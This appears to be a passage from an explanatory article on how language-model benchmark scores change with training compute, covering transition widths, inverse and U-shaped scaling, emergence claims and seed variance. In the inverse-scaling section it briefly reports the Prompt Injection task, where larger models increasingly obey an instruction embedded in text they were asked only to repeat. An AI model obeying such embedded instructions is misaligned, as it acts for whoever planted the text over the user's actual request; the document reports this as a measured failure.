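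The theory also implies a relationship between a skill's frequency and the compute needed to learn it. A model needs parameters in proportion to k to have room for the first k skills. It also needs training data in proportion to k^(α+1) to see enough examples of the rarest of them. If developers increase both so that neither is the bottleneck, the required compute grows as k^(α+2). Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 in the Pythia models. With that value, a skill ten times rarer would take 1.9 OOM more compute to learn.

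A spread of 1 OOM in item midpoints would require the frequencies of the skills behind the items to have a standard deviation of only about a factor of 3. MMLU's maximum spread of 1.65 OOM corresponds to a factor of 7. That seems modest for an exam with 57 subjects, so the theory can easily produce wide transitions.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data.

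Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single scale, but on most it improved at several. This is consistent with the theory if most predictions draw on several skills, since each gradual curve would then be an average of sharp steps. But a model that learns continuously would produce gradual curves too. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also note that even the sharp drops might be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

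They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's parameters would have to change to predict them better, as a rough way to find tokens that use the same skill. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 the theory predicts. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strict test of it.

The idea of a common order has better support. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, translating it or putting it in capitals, during the first trillion tokens of training. The order in which models reached 80% accuracy was similar across model families, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Some of this agreement may come from tasks that neither model in a pair ever learned, because such tasks all count as learned last.

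Some tasks combined others, for example by turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. This suggests that skills depend on one another, whereas Michaud and colleagues treat them as independent. Liu and colleagues did not test whether frequency explains the order in which the tasks emerged.

Researchers also disagree about how a skill's frequency would determine when a model learns it. *Physics of Skill Learning*, a 2025 paper, argues that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. It proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off learning the next. However, Michaud and colleagues trained their artificial networks with Adam, a more elaborate algorithm, and found that the networks still generally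 learned common subtasks first. Models may therefore learn common skills earlier even if learning time isn't exactly inversely proportional to frequency.

The theory has the most trouble explaining items on which performance gets worse as compute increases. In the theory's simple form, more compute only adds skills, so a HumanEval problem that a small model solves should not become harder for a larger one. BIG-Bench Hard items on which performance goes up and down are difficult to explain for a similar reason. The theory plausibly explains why averages are smooth, but it does not fully explain the results on individual items.

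### Narrow and broad benchmarks

If averaging over different items widens a transition, a benchmark made from one narrow kind of problem should have a sharper transition than a broad one. Michaud and colleagues draw this conclusion from their theory. Performance on a task should improve suddenly if the task depends on one skill or on several that models learn close together, and gradually if its skills are far apart in the learning order.

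A benchmark that combines tests with different midpoints can rise more slowly than the individual tests, even without discrete skills or any difference in the model. For example, if ten narrow tests each have a width of 1.5 OOM and their midpoints have a standard deviation of 1 OOM, the combined benchmark has a width of 2.8 OOM. Researchers could therefore report the same answers from the same models as ten fairly sharp transitions or a single gradual one.

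The widths from Krajewski and colleagues' models only partly fit this prediction. GSM8K, where every item is a school mathematics problem, has about half the width of ARC-Easy, which covers many areas of science. But HumanEval, which contains only short programming problems, has an estimated width of 7.6 OOM. Much of that figure is extrapolation, but it suggests that problems of the same type can still need very different amounts of compute. For this prediction, a benchmark counts as narrow only if its items have similar midpoints.

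Filtering questions can also narrow a benchmark's transition. In the example with a width of 2.6 OOM, removing the easier half of the items reduces the spread from 1 to 0.6 OOM and the width to about 1.8 OOM. Test creators do something like this when they discard questions that existing models answer correctly. But the filter has to track difficulty for language models. ARC-Challenge contains only questions that simple word-matching methods got wrong, yet its estimated width is 7.2 OOM, almost the same as ARC-Easy's.

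A broad benchmark can also make a sharp change in one skill almost invisible. If 1% of its items test that skill and their accuracy jumps from 10% to 90%, the overall score rises by only 0.8 points. On a test the size of MMLU, that is about twice the standard error of a single score.

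## Curves that fall before they rise

On some tasks, accuracy falls as training compute grows. Researchers call this inverse scaling, or U-shaped scaling if accuracy later recovers. A rising logistic curve cannot describe either pattern, so fitting one to such scores can give a meaningless transition width.

### How a fall shows in the scores

Hindsight Neglect is a set of 315 questions about bets. In one, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins, and the question is whether he made the right decision. The answer is no, because the bet loses $46.70 on average. However, the prompt starts with ten solved questions in which every good bet happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. A model could easily learn the wrong rule from these examples, that a bet is the right decision if it wins.

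Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four sizes of Google's PaLM on this task. Accuracy was 46.7% at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, 20.0% at 3.7 × 10^22, 44.8% at 2.9 × 10^23 and 88.3% at 2.5 × 10^24. Random guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the second model scored more than ten standard errors below chance and must have learned something that leads it to the wrong answer.

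A logistic with a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 100% fits these scores very badly. Three of the four are below the floor, so the best-fitting curve stays at 50% through the third model and then jumps. The steeper the jump, the better the fit, so the software will report a width close to zero. If the floor is free to vary, its fitted value is about 33%, which is 13 points too low for the smallest model and 13 points too high for the next one.

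When more models are measured, the residuals (measured minus fitted scores) for a U-shaped task tend to be positive at low compute, negative in the middle and positive again at the top, whereas ordinary noise would mix the signs. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking plots and regression diagnostics before relying on any scaling curve.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Most of the well-known cases come from a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Each entry included a task with at least 300 examples, plots of how GPT-3 models did on it, and an argument for why it mattered. The organizers then ran the tasks on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and some had post-training.

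A true-or-false test with its answers swapped would show inverse scaling too, so they also paid people to answer a sample of at least 50 examples from each winning task. These people agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

The contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and none won the larger prizes, partly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in practice. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

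| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of a tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when told to end with "heavy" |
| Imitation of errors in the training text | Modus Tollens | rejecting a valid deduction that people often get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | rounding to two decimal places instead of two significant digits |
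| Correct examples suggest a wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | judging a bet by its outcome |

NeQA shows how an easier task can produce a fall. It adds "not" after "is" in ordinary multiple-choice questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon" (the right answer). The smallest models can't handle the format and score near 50%. Somewhat larger ones can identify a beagle as a dog but fail to account for the "not", so they choose "dog" and fall below chance. For many model families this happens beyond about 10^22 FLOP. A model that can also handle the negation should do well, which would complete the U-shaped curve.

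This account seems to apply less to memorized text. A larger model might learn when to follow the prompt instead of its memory, but it also memorizes more. In the Prompt Injection task, models must repeat or capitalize a sentence that contains an instruction, without obeying that instruction. Models instead improved until about 10^21 FLOP and then got worse as they began to obey, a pattern called inverted-U scaling.

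The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because people searched for tasks that had it. As a rough guide, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 12 out of 204 BIG-Bench tasks with inverse scaling, and finds it on 7.7% of the standard benchmark problems it tested. Asking for brief answers greatly reduced the effect, so large models may fail some of these problems only because they write too much.

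### PaLM on the same tasks

The largest PaLM model took about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Wei and colleagues classed six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped, four as inverse and one as rising:

| Task | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | U-shaped |
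| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | inverse |
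| Prompt Injection (loss, lower is better) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | rising |

Performance recovers, but often only partly. The largest model beats the smallest only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs, and McKenzie and colleagues question the U-shaped label for NeQA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction for this reason. The labels are also judgment calls, since the loss on Prompt Injection improves at the end too. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so the smallest model's perfect score probably reflects a habit of answering "Yes" rather than skill at logic.

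The first version of the paper covered only the four first-round winners and used altered prompts. An organizer of the contest objected that the tasks were no longer the same. Some now included a solved example, which is a big hint, and one had fewer of the misleading examples that made it hard. When Wei and colleagues switched to the original prompts, the number of U-shaped tasks among the four dropped from three to two. It went back to three when they found they had swapped two scores. The table uses the original prompts and the corrected scores.

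The objection was a good one, because the results depend heavily on the prompt. With one solved example, all four inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat, but this depended on the example. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4% when each question came with a different random example and 0.2% when every question came with the same one. Chain of thought raised the largest model's NeQA score to 89.0% but lowered its Sig Figs score to 32.5%. For the chain-of-thought scores, the model had to write its answer in the right format, so their chance floor also differs from the table's.

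### Newer models

Several of the tasks are now easy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. More reasoning usually helped or made little difference, although Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap when it reasoned at length. These models had extensive post-training, so the results don't show that pretraining compute alone would have brought each curve back up.

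Declines caused by memorized associations have been more persistent. GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. In *Code over Words* (2026), Llama 3 70B was worse than Llama 3 8B at accepting game rules that contradict the usual meanings of words. When the rules were written as code, which removes the familiar associations, the larger model did better than the smaller one.

Falls also occur in models that process images. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared smaller and larger models within four families and found 13 subtasks, including jigsaw puzzles and organic chemistry, on which a larger model did worse in at least three of the families. With so many comparisons, some falls will occur by chance, so agreement between families is stronger evidence than any single fall.

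### Opposite trends within one benchmark

A benchmark's total score can hide falling scores on some of its questions. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) argues that this explains why some benchmarks stay flat for a long time and then rise.

They tested 56 open models on MMLU and replaced accuracy with a continuous score:

score = −(1 − p)²

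Here p is the probability the model gives the correct option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities sum to 100%. The score is averaged over questions, and a perfect model gets 0. A model that gives each of four options 25% gets −0.56. If p rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong option still has the highest probability, accuracy doesn't change, but the score improves from −0.81 to −0.64.

They placed the start of MMLU's rise by eye at 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. They then ranked its 14,042 questions by the average score that models below that threshold got on each, and split them into ten equal groups.

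On the hardest questions, the score fell and then rose with compute, in a U shape. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose steadily, with the second rise starting at roughly the threshold. Across the groups in between, the curve changed gradually from one pattern to the other.

These trends can cancel out. In an invented example, a benchmark is half easy questions and half hard ones, and both halves start with a score of −0.56. The easy half improves to −0.46 and then slips to −0.54, while the hard half falls to −0.66 and then recovers to −0.58. The average is −0.56 at all three points, so the benchmark looks flat even though both halves are changing. The average starts to climb once both halves improve together.

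Wu and Lo suggest that distractors cause the U-shaped curve on hard questions. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow from", and the small models gave 18% to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy". They gave 29% to the option that would be right without the negation, but also 29% to another wrong option, so this example is weak evidence. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, in which a model's test error falls, rises as it overfits, and falls again as it gets larger still. They did not test either explanation directly.

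Part of the cancellation may come from the sorting. If small models know nothing about a subject, they score at chance on average, and ranking questions by those scores puts the lucky guesses in the easy groups and the unlucky ones in the hard groups. One of the "easiest" questions asks how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models favored the correct answer, 90%, but it was also option A and the largest number. A better test would rank the questions using half of the small models and plot the scores of the other half.

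When Wu and Lo used accuracy instead, scores on the hardest groups fell to nearly zero and stayed there, without a clear U. They found similar opposite trends on five BIG-Bench tasks, but not on ARC, HellaSwag or a story comprehension test, where scores improve steadily from the start. This supports a link between the opposite trends and a flat start, although small models also know more of the answers on those three tests, so lucky guesses would affect the sorting less.

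### Predicting the rise

Wu and Lo use the opposite trends to forecast the rise, with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Split the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, and set the medium group aside.
2. Using only models below the threshold, fit a polynomial in the logarithm of compute to each of the other two groups, of degree 5 for the easy questions and degree 2 for the hard ones.
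3. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models, shifted so that its average matches theirs.

On MMLU, this approach predicted the later rise, while a sigmoid fitted to the same small models did not. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic task, the sigmoid's forecast was reasonable but missed the acceleration.

However, much of the predicted rise comes from the choice of polynomial. A parabola fitted to a fall that is leveling off has to turn upwards, whether or not the models' performance does. Higher-degree polynomials for either group forecast poorly, and on MMLU the degree-5 version failed when the cut-off for the small models moved down by just 0.2 OOM. The threshold also came from looking at models that had already passed it, so a forecaster with only small models would not know where it was.

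The method can't provide a transition width either, because polynomials don't level off at a ceiling. It is more useful for showing why to look at groups of questions separately when the total score is flat.

### Fitting a curve with a fall

If there are enough models, the fall and the rise can each have their own logistic curve. Let T be the share of items on which a model does the real task, and D the share of the remaining items on which it falls for the distractor. If it does neither, it guesses and is right with probability g. Then

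accuracy = T + (1 − T) × (1 − D) × g

T and D both rise with the logarithm of compute. Accuracy starts at g, falls as D rises, and approaches 100% as T rises. This form is safer than adding a falling curve to a rising one because the result always stays between 0 and 100%.

The formula has four unknowns, a midpoint and a slope for each curve. It can therefore pass exactly through PaLM's four scores on Hindsight Neglect, which makes the example an illustration and not a test. The distractor's midpoint comes out at 9 × 10^21 FLOP and the real task's at 3.8 × 10^23. The width depends heavily on the treatment:

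| Treatment of the Hindsight Neglect scores | Width |
|---|---|
| One logistic through all four models, floor at 50% | close to zero |
| One logistic through the two largest models, floor at the lowest score (20%) | 1.6 OOM |
| Two curves, width of the real task, from T = 10% to T = 90% | 1.8 OOM |
| Two curves, usual width from chance to ceiling, from 55% to 95% accuracy | 1.1 OOM |

The last two rows describe the same curve. By the time accuracy has recovered to the chance floor, the model is already doing the real task on almost half of the items. Counting only the part above chance therefore cuts off the start of the rise, which alone can make a recovery from below chance look sudden. If the distractor fully determines the model's answers before performance on the real task begins to rise, the usual width is 62% of the real task's width with two options and 74% with four.

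Fitting two curves is worthwhile only if there are several models on each side of the lowest point and at least one more to check the fit. With fewer models, it is better to fit only those from the lowest point onwards and use the lowest score as the floor. Like other cut-offs, this one should be a level of compute and not a score, because dropping every score below chance would leave only one model on Hindsight Neglect. The true lowest point may also lie between two tested models. The two smallest models on this benchmark are 2.2 OOM apart, so the width should be reported as a range. If accuracy never recovers, the curve has no transition width, and only the compute at which accuracy falls below chance can be reported.

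When only some questions in a benchmark cause the fall, it makes sense to fit the others separately for forecasting, as Xu and colleagues do with their predictable clusters. The resulting width applies only to the questions that were fitted, so anyone who reports it should also report the share of questions left out.

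## Checking a claim of sudden emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey by researchers at Google and elsewhere, contains the best-known catalogue of sudden rises. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. When plotted against training compute, accuracy on such an ability stays near chance up to some amount of compute, then climbs well above chance. According to the survey, extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb.

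This definition doesn't specify how much compute the rise takes. A benchmark with a transition width of 4 OOM can qualify if the smaller models are far enough below its midpoint to score near chance. To learn whether the rise is also narrow, we have to look at which models people tested.

### The catalogue and its gaps

The survey lists nine cases in which a model with ordinary few-shot prompts first scored clearly above chance. (It also lists techniques that help only above some scale, such as chain of thought.) The last column of the table is the distance in training compute to the next smaller model in the same family, calculated from the survey's own compute figures:

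| Task | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) | Next smaller model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10^22 | 6.7B | 0.3 OOM |
| Detecting toxic comments | Gopher 7.1B | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.4B | 0.7 OOM |
| Word in Context (comparing a word's meaning in two sentences) | PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 62B | 0.9 OOM |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10^23 | 13B | 1.1 OOM |
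| MMLU | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10^23 | 13B | 1.1 OOM |
| Mapping concepts such as directions onto a text grid | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10^23 | 13B | 1.1 OOM |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher 280B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 7.1B | 1.6 OOM |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher 280B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 7.1B | 1.6 OOM |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla 70B | 5.6 × 10^23 | 7.1B | 1.8 OOM |

In six of the nine cases, the gap is more than one order of magnitude. A jump across such a gap shows that this part of the rise happened somewhere within it, but not how much compute the rise took. Gopher's jump on TruthfulQA, for example, could have taken a twofold increase in compute or a fortyfold one.

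Two of the survey's authors also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by looking at their curves. They labeled 67 as emergent, 58 as smoothly increasing and 45 as flat, meaning no model beat chance. The other 40 fit none of these groups, some because they had too few questions. The emergent group has no obvious theme. A fairly low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, even though some of the first examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

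Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 first rose above chance with PaLM. On 14 of these, PaLM 62B scored above chance and GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not. Extra compute can't explain the difference, because PaLM 62B was trained with 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23) or LaMDA (5.5 × 10^23). The survey suggests better training data and differences in architecture as possible explanations.

Even a very small change in training can raise a score from near chance to well above it. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes a version of PaLM 540B that Google trained a little further with a different objective. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0% on Navigate, a BIG-Bench task that asks whether a series of moves leads back to the start and on which random guessing would score 50%. A jump is therefore evidence about compute only if the models before and after it belong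 to the same family.

### Bounds from the spacing of models

GPT-3 is a good family for this check because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced it, gives scores at eight sizes. In the "removing symbols" task, the model must recover a word such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". This task is similar to, but simpler than, the word-unscrambling task that the survey lists as emergent. TriviaQA is included for comparison because its scores rise smoothly. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the four MMLU scores.

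| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap to previous | Two-digit addition | Removing symbols | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.3 × 10^20 | | 2.0% | 0.1% | | 7.0% |
| 350M | 6.4 × 10^20 | 0.45 OOM | 4.1% | 0.3% | | 16.3% |
| 760M | 1.4 × 10^21 | 0.33 OOM | 3.5% | 2.2% | | 26.5% |
| 1.3B | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.24 OOM | 4.5% | 4.2% | | 32.1% |
| 2.7B | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.30 OOM | 8.9% | 6.6% | 25.9% | 42.3% |
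| 6.7B | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.40 OOM | 11.9% | 11.0% | 24.9% | 51.6% |
| 13B | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.28 OOM | 55.5% | 27.3% | 26.0% | 57.5% |
| 175B | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.13 OOM | 100.0% | 67.2% | 43.9% | 71.2% |

If accuracy never falls as compute grows, these scores put limits on the transition width without any assumption about the shape of the curve. Take two-digit addition, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%. The 10% mark lies between the 2.7B and 6.7B models, and the 90% mark lies between the 13B and 175B models. The shortest possible transition therefore runs from 6.7B to 13B, and the longest from 2.7B to 175B:

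lower bound = log₁₀(2.31 × 10^22 / 1.20 × 10^22) = 0.3 OOM

upper bound = log₁₀(3.14 × 10^23 / 4.77 × 10^21) = 1.8 OOM

The same steps give bounds for the other tasks, including three-digit addition, on which the three largest models scored 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%. MMLU's floor is 25%.

| Task | 10% mark | 90% mark | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | between 2.7B and 6.7B | between 13B and 175B | 0.3 OOM | 1.8 OOM |
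| Three-digit addition | between 13B and 175B | beyond 175B | 0 | none |
| MMLU | between 13B and 175B | beyond 175B | 0 | none |
| Removing symbols | between 2.7B and 6.7B | beyond 175B | 1.4 OOM | none |
| TriviaQA | between 125M and 350M | beyond 175B | 2.7 OOM | none |

The lower bound for TriviaQA is higher than the upper bound for two-digit addition, so addition has the narrower transition. Its transition is also narrower than any of the whole-benchmark estimates given earlier, the smallest of which was 2.3 OOM. The choice of floor doesn't change this: with a floor of 4%, roughly what the models from 350M to 1.3B score, the bounds for addition become 0 and 1.4 OOM.

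Accuracy on two-digit addition rises very steeply between the 6.7B and 13B models, from 12% to 56%, while compute roughly doubles. OpenAI used 2,000 problems, so the standard error is about one percentage point, and the two models are too close in compute for the gap between them to explain the jump. This is decent evidence for a sudden rise, although it depends on one training run at each size.

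Removing symbols is a less clear case. Its width is at least 1.4 OOM, and a logistic curve through the 6.7B and 175B scores gives 2.2 OOM. A rough upper limit is 3.6 OOM, because the 10% and 50% marks are at most 1.8 OOM apart and a symmetric curve would be at most twice that wide. The limit is rough because symmetry fails for TriviaQA. The same reasoning limits TriviaQA to 3.5 OOM, but on a logistic curve that narrow, GPT-3 175B would score at least 86% instead of 71%.

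A wide transition can start suddenly, as on MMLU. The catalogue lists GPT-3 175B as the point of emergence, but its score is only a quarter of the way from chance to 100%. A logistic through the 13B and 175B scores would have a width of 1.5 OOM, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 OOM for the Llama families. The letter format probably explains the difference, because it keeps weak models' scores at chance, which makes the start of the rise look steep.

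### Linearity and breakthroughness

The BIG-Bench team, led by Aarohi Srivastava, proposed two formulas in 2022 for sorting tasks without judging each chart by eye. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) applies both to Meta's OPT models. A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one, and the improvement is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes first:

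linearity = improvement / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = improvement / √(median of the squared steps)

One enormous step raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median. A task with a single jump therefore has low linearity and high breakthroughness, while a steady climb gives two similar values. The GPT-3 scores behave as intended:

| Task | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
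| TriviaQA | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Removing symbols | 4.1 | 28 |
| Two-digit addition | 4.1 | 33 |
| Three-digit addition | 2.9 | 321 |

But neither number measures a width. The symbol-removal task and two-digit addition have nearly the same values, although symbol removal probably has a much wider transition. The value for three-digit addition is so large because the median step is only 0.25 percentage points, or 5 problems out of 2,000. With a median step of one point, the value would be 80.

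Linearity values are not comparable between families with different numbers of models. With n equal steps, both formulas give n. With one jump and no other change, linearity is √n. For GPT-3's seven steps, linearity is 7 for a straight line and 2.6 for a single jump, which are easy to tell apart. For PaLM's two steps, the values are 2 and 1.4.

**Test size.** If most models score at chance, the median step is mostly sampling error. The difference between two scores has a standard error √2 times that of a single score, and half of such differences are smaller than 0.67 times their own standard error. The median step is therefore about 0.95 times the standard error of a single score. Suppose scores on a four-option test stay at chance for most models and then jump by 50 points. The test's breakthroughness is about 19 with 250 questions and about 143 with 14,000, even though the underlying curve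 is the same. On a test with written answers, several small models may score exactly zero, which can make the median step zero and breakthroughness infinite.

The formulas use the order of the models but not the distances between them. If accuracy rose by the same amount per OOM across the eight GPT-3 models, the large gap between the last two models would make the last step large, and breakthroughness would be 9.5 instead of 7. Dividing each step by its gap in OOM would fix this.

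*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of BIG-Bench's 450 authors, summarizes which kinds of task score high. Tasks that depend on knowledge or memorization tended to improve gradually. Breakthroughs were typical of tasks with several steps or components and of tasks with brittle scoring, so the metric itself may create some of the jumps.

The labels for individual tasks are not very stable, however. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* picks 12 linear tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks for the OPT models, using a check of the charts by eye because formulas alone did not sort the tasks reliably. The emergence survey, which covers other model families, classes only three of the six breakthrough tasks as emergent: describing lines of code, judging which phrases are related, and matching Swahili and English proverbs. It classes two others as smoothly increasing and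 sets aside the sixth because it has too few questions. It also classes three of the 12 linear tasks as emergent.

The OPT study also tested snapshots from partway through training, which fills gaps between models without training more of them. The finished 30B and 175B models took about 5 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a gap of 0.8 OOM. The earliest snapshot of the 175B model took only about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, so its snapshots cover the whole gap. In the study, accuracy on the six breakthrough tasks fluctuated a lot between snapshots but climbed gradually overall. This suggests that the jumps between finished models partly reflect missing data points. The snapshots don't measure the width directly, because a partly trained large model differs from a fully trained smaller one with the same compute.

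### Does one gain predict the next?

If each task improves at a steady rate, a large gain from one model to the next should be followed by another large gain. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, tested this with published scores by comparing each BIG-Bench task's gain from PaLM 8B to 62B with its gain from 62B to 540B. The first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.04). Results for DeepMind's Gopher models on BIG-Bench and MMLU were similar, and the post concluded that recent progress on a task does not help predict progress with the next model.

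Several replies blamed noise. Many tasks have few questions, the smaller Gopher models were close to chance on MMLU, and each model comes from a single training run. One commenter argued that the 62 tasks in a comparison are closer to one observation than to 62, because all of the scores come from the same few models.

The post's author answered that pure noise should produce a negative correlation, not zero. The middle model's score enters both gains, so if it is too high by luck, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. The smallest Gopher models did show a negative correlation. Another commenter replied that a correlation near zero would therefore imply some real signal, just enough to offset the noise.

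Both sides are right about the arithmetic. If the errors in the three scores are independent,

covariance of measured gains = covariance of true gains − error variance of the middle score

Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3. A task with 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points at 50% accuracy. The covariance is then 0.3 × 100 − 25 = 5 and the variance of each measured gain is 100 + 2 × 25 = 150, so the measured correlation is only 0.03. The author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel in every dataset, but they don't have to cancel exactly, since an R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2. One commenter found that PaLM's correlation was positive, particularly after converting the scores to log-odds.

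In a different reply, a commenter took the near-zero correlations between the first and second gains as evidence that transitions are narrow. The argument assumes that every task follows a logistic curve with an unpredictable midpoint. A narrow transition would then usually begin and end within one step between models, so the first gain would do little to predict the second. Transitions wider than about 3 orders of magnitude would tend to span both steps and give a positive correlation.

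This inference is weak, because wide transitions with noisy scores can give the same result. Extremely narrow transitions don't necessarily give zero correlation either. If every task switched instantly from unsolved to solved, and a fifth of the tasks switched during each step, no task could gain twice, and the correlation between successive gains would be −0.25. The R² would then be 0.06, which is close to the PaLM figure, but the commenter found a correlation of the opposite sign. The 2022 result is a good reason not to forecast a task's next gain from its last one, but distinguishing narrow transitions from noise requires more than three models per family.

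### Repeating the training run

Testing more model sizes still may not be enough, because two models with the same size, data and recipe can get very different scores. Training starts from random parameter values and usually uses shuffled data, and a number called the seed determines both the starting values and the data order. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when only the seed changes in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

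Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned to handle longer numbers and one that had mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average score of those runs, mostly rose gradually. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

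The only real threshold was the smallest size at which any run succeeded, which was three layers or, when the researchers varied the width instead, two attention heads per layer. Some runs succeeded at that size, but most did not until the models were much larger. A researcher with only one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

An invented example shows how this can distort a transition width. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes spaced half an OOM apart. The average score climbs steadily over 2 OOM. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which would suggest a width of less than half an OOM. There is a 41% chance that the score falls at least once as size increases, and a 2% chance that all five runs have the same outcome. A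 drop towards chance-level performance at a larger size is therefore a useful warning sign.

Training large models hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions:

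| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy across the 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 5% | mostly near zero |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 10% | one group near zero, another at 25% or higher |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | more than 20% | all around 25% or higher |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10% | all around 25% or higher |

The runs that scored near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. The split therefore mainly reflects format rather than knowledge, which fits earlier evidence that MMLU scores start to rise once a model can answer by letter. The test is also indirect, because the rest of each network kept what it had learned in its original training.

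A follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), avoids that problem by using models with separate full training runs. It examines Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. It finds that some abilities appear abruptly and at random points during training, when the model learns the attention patterns the task needs. But training the largest of these models took only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, so it remains unclear how much the seed matters at the scale of GPT-3 13B, where two-digit addition improved quickly.

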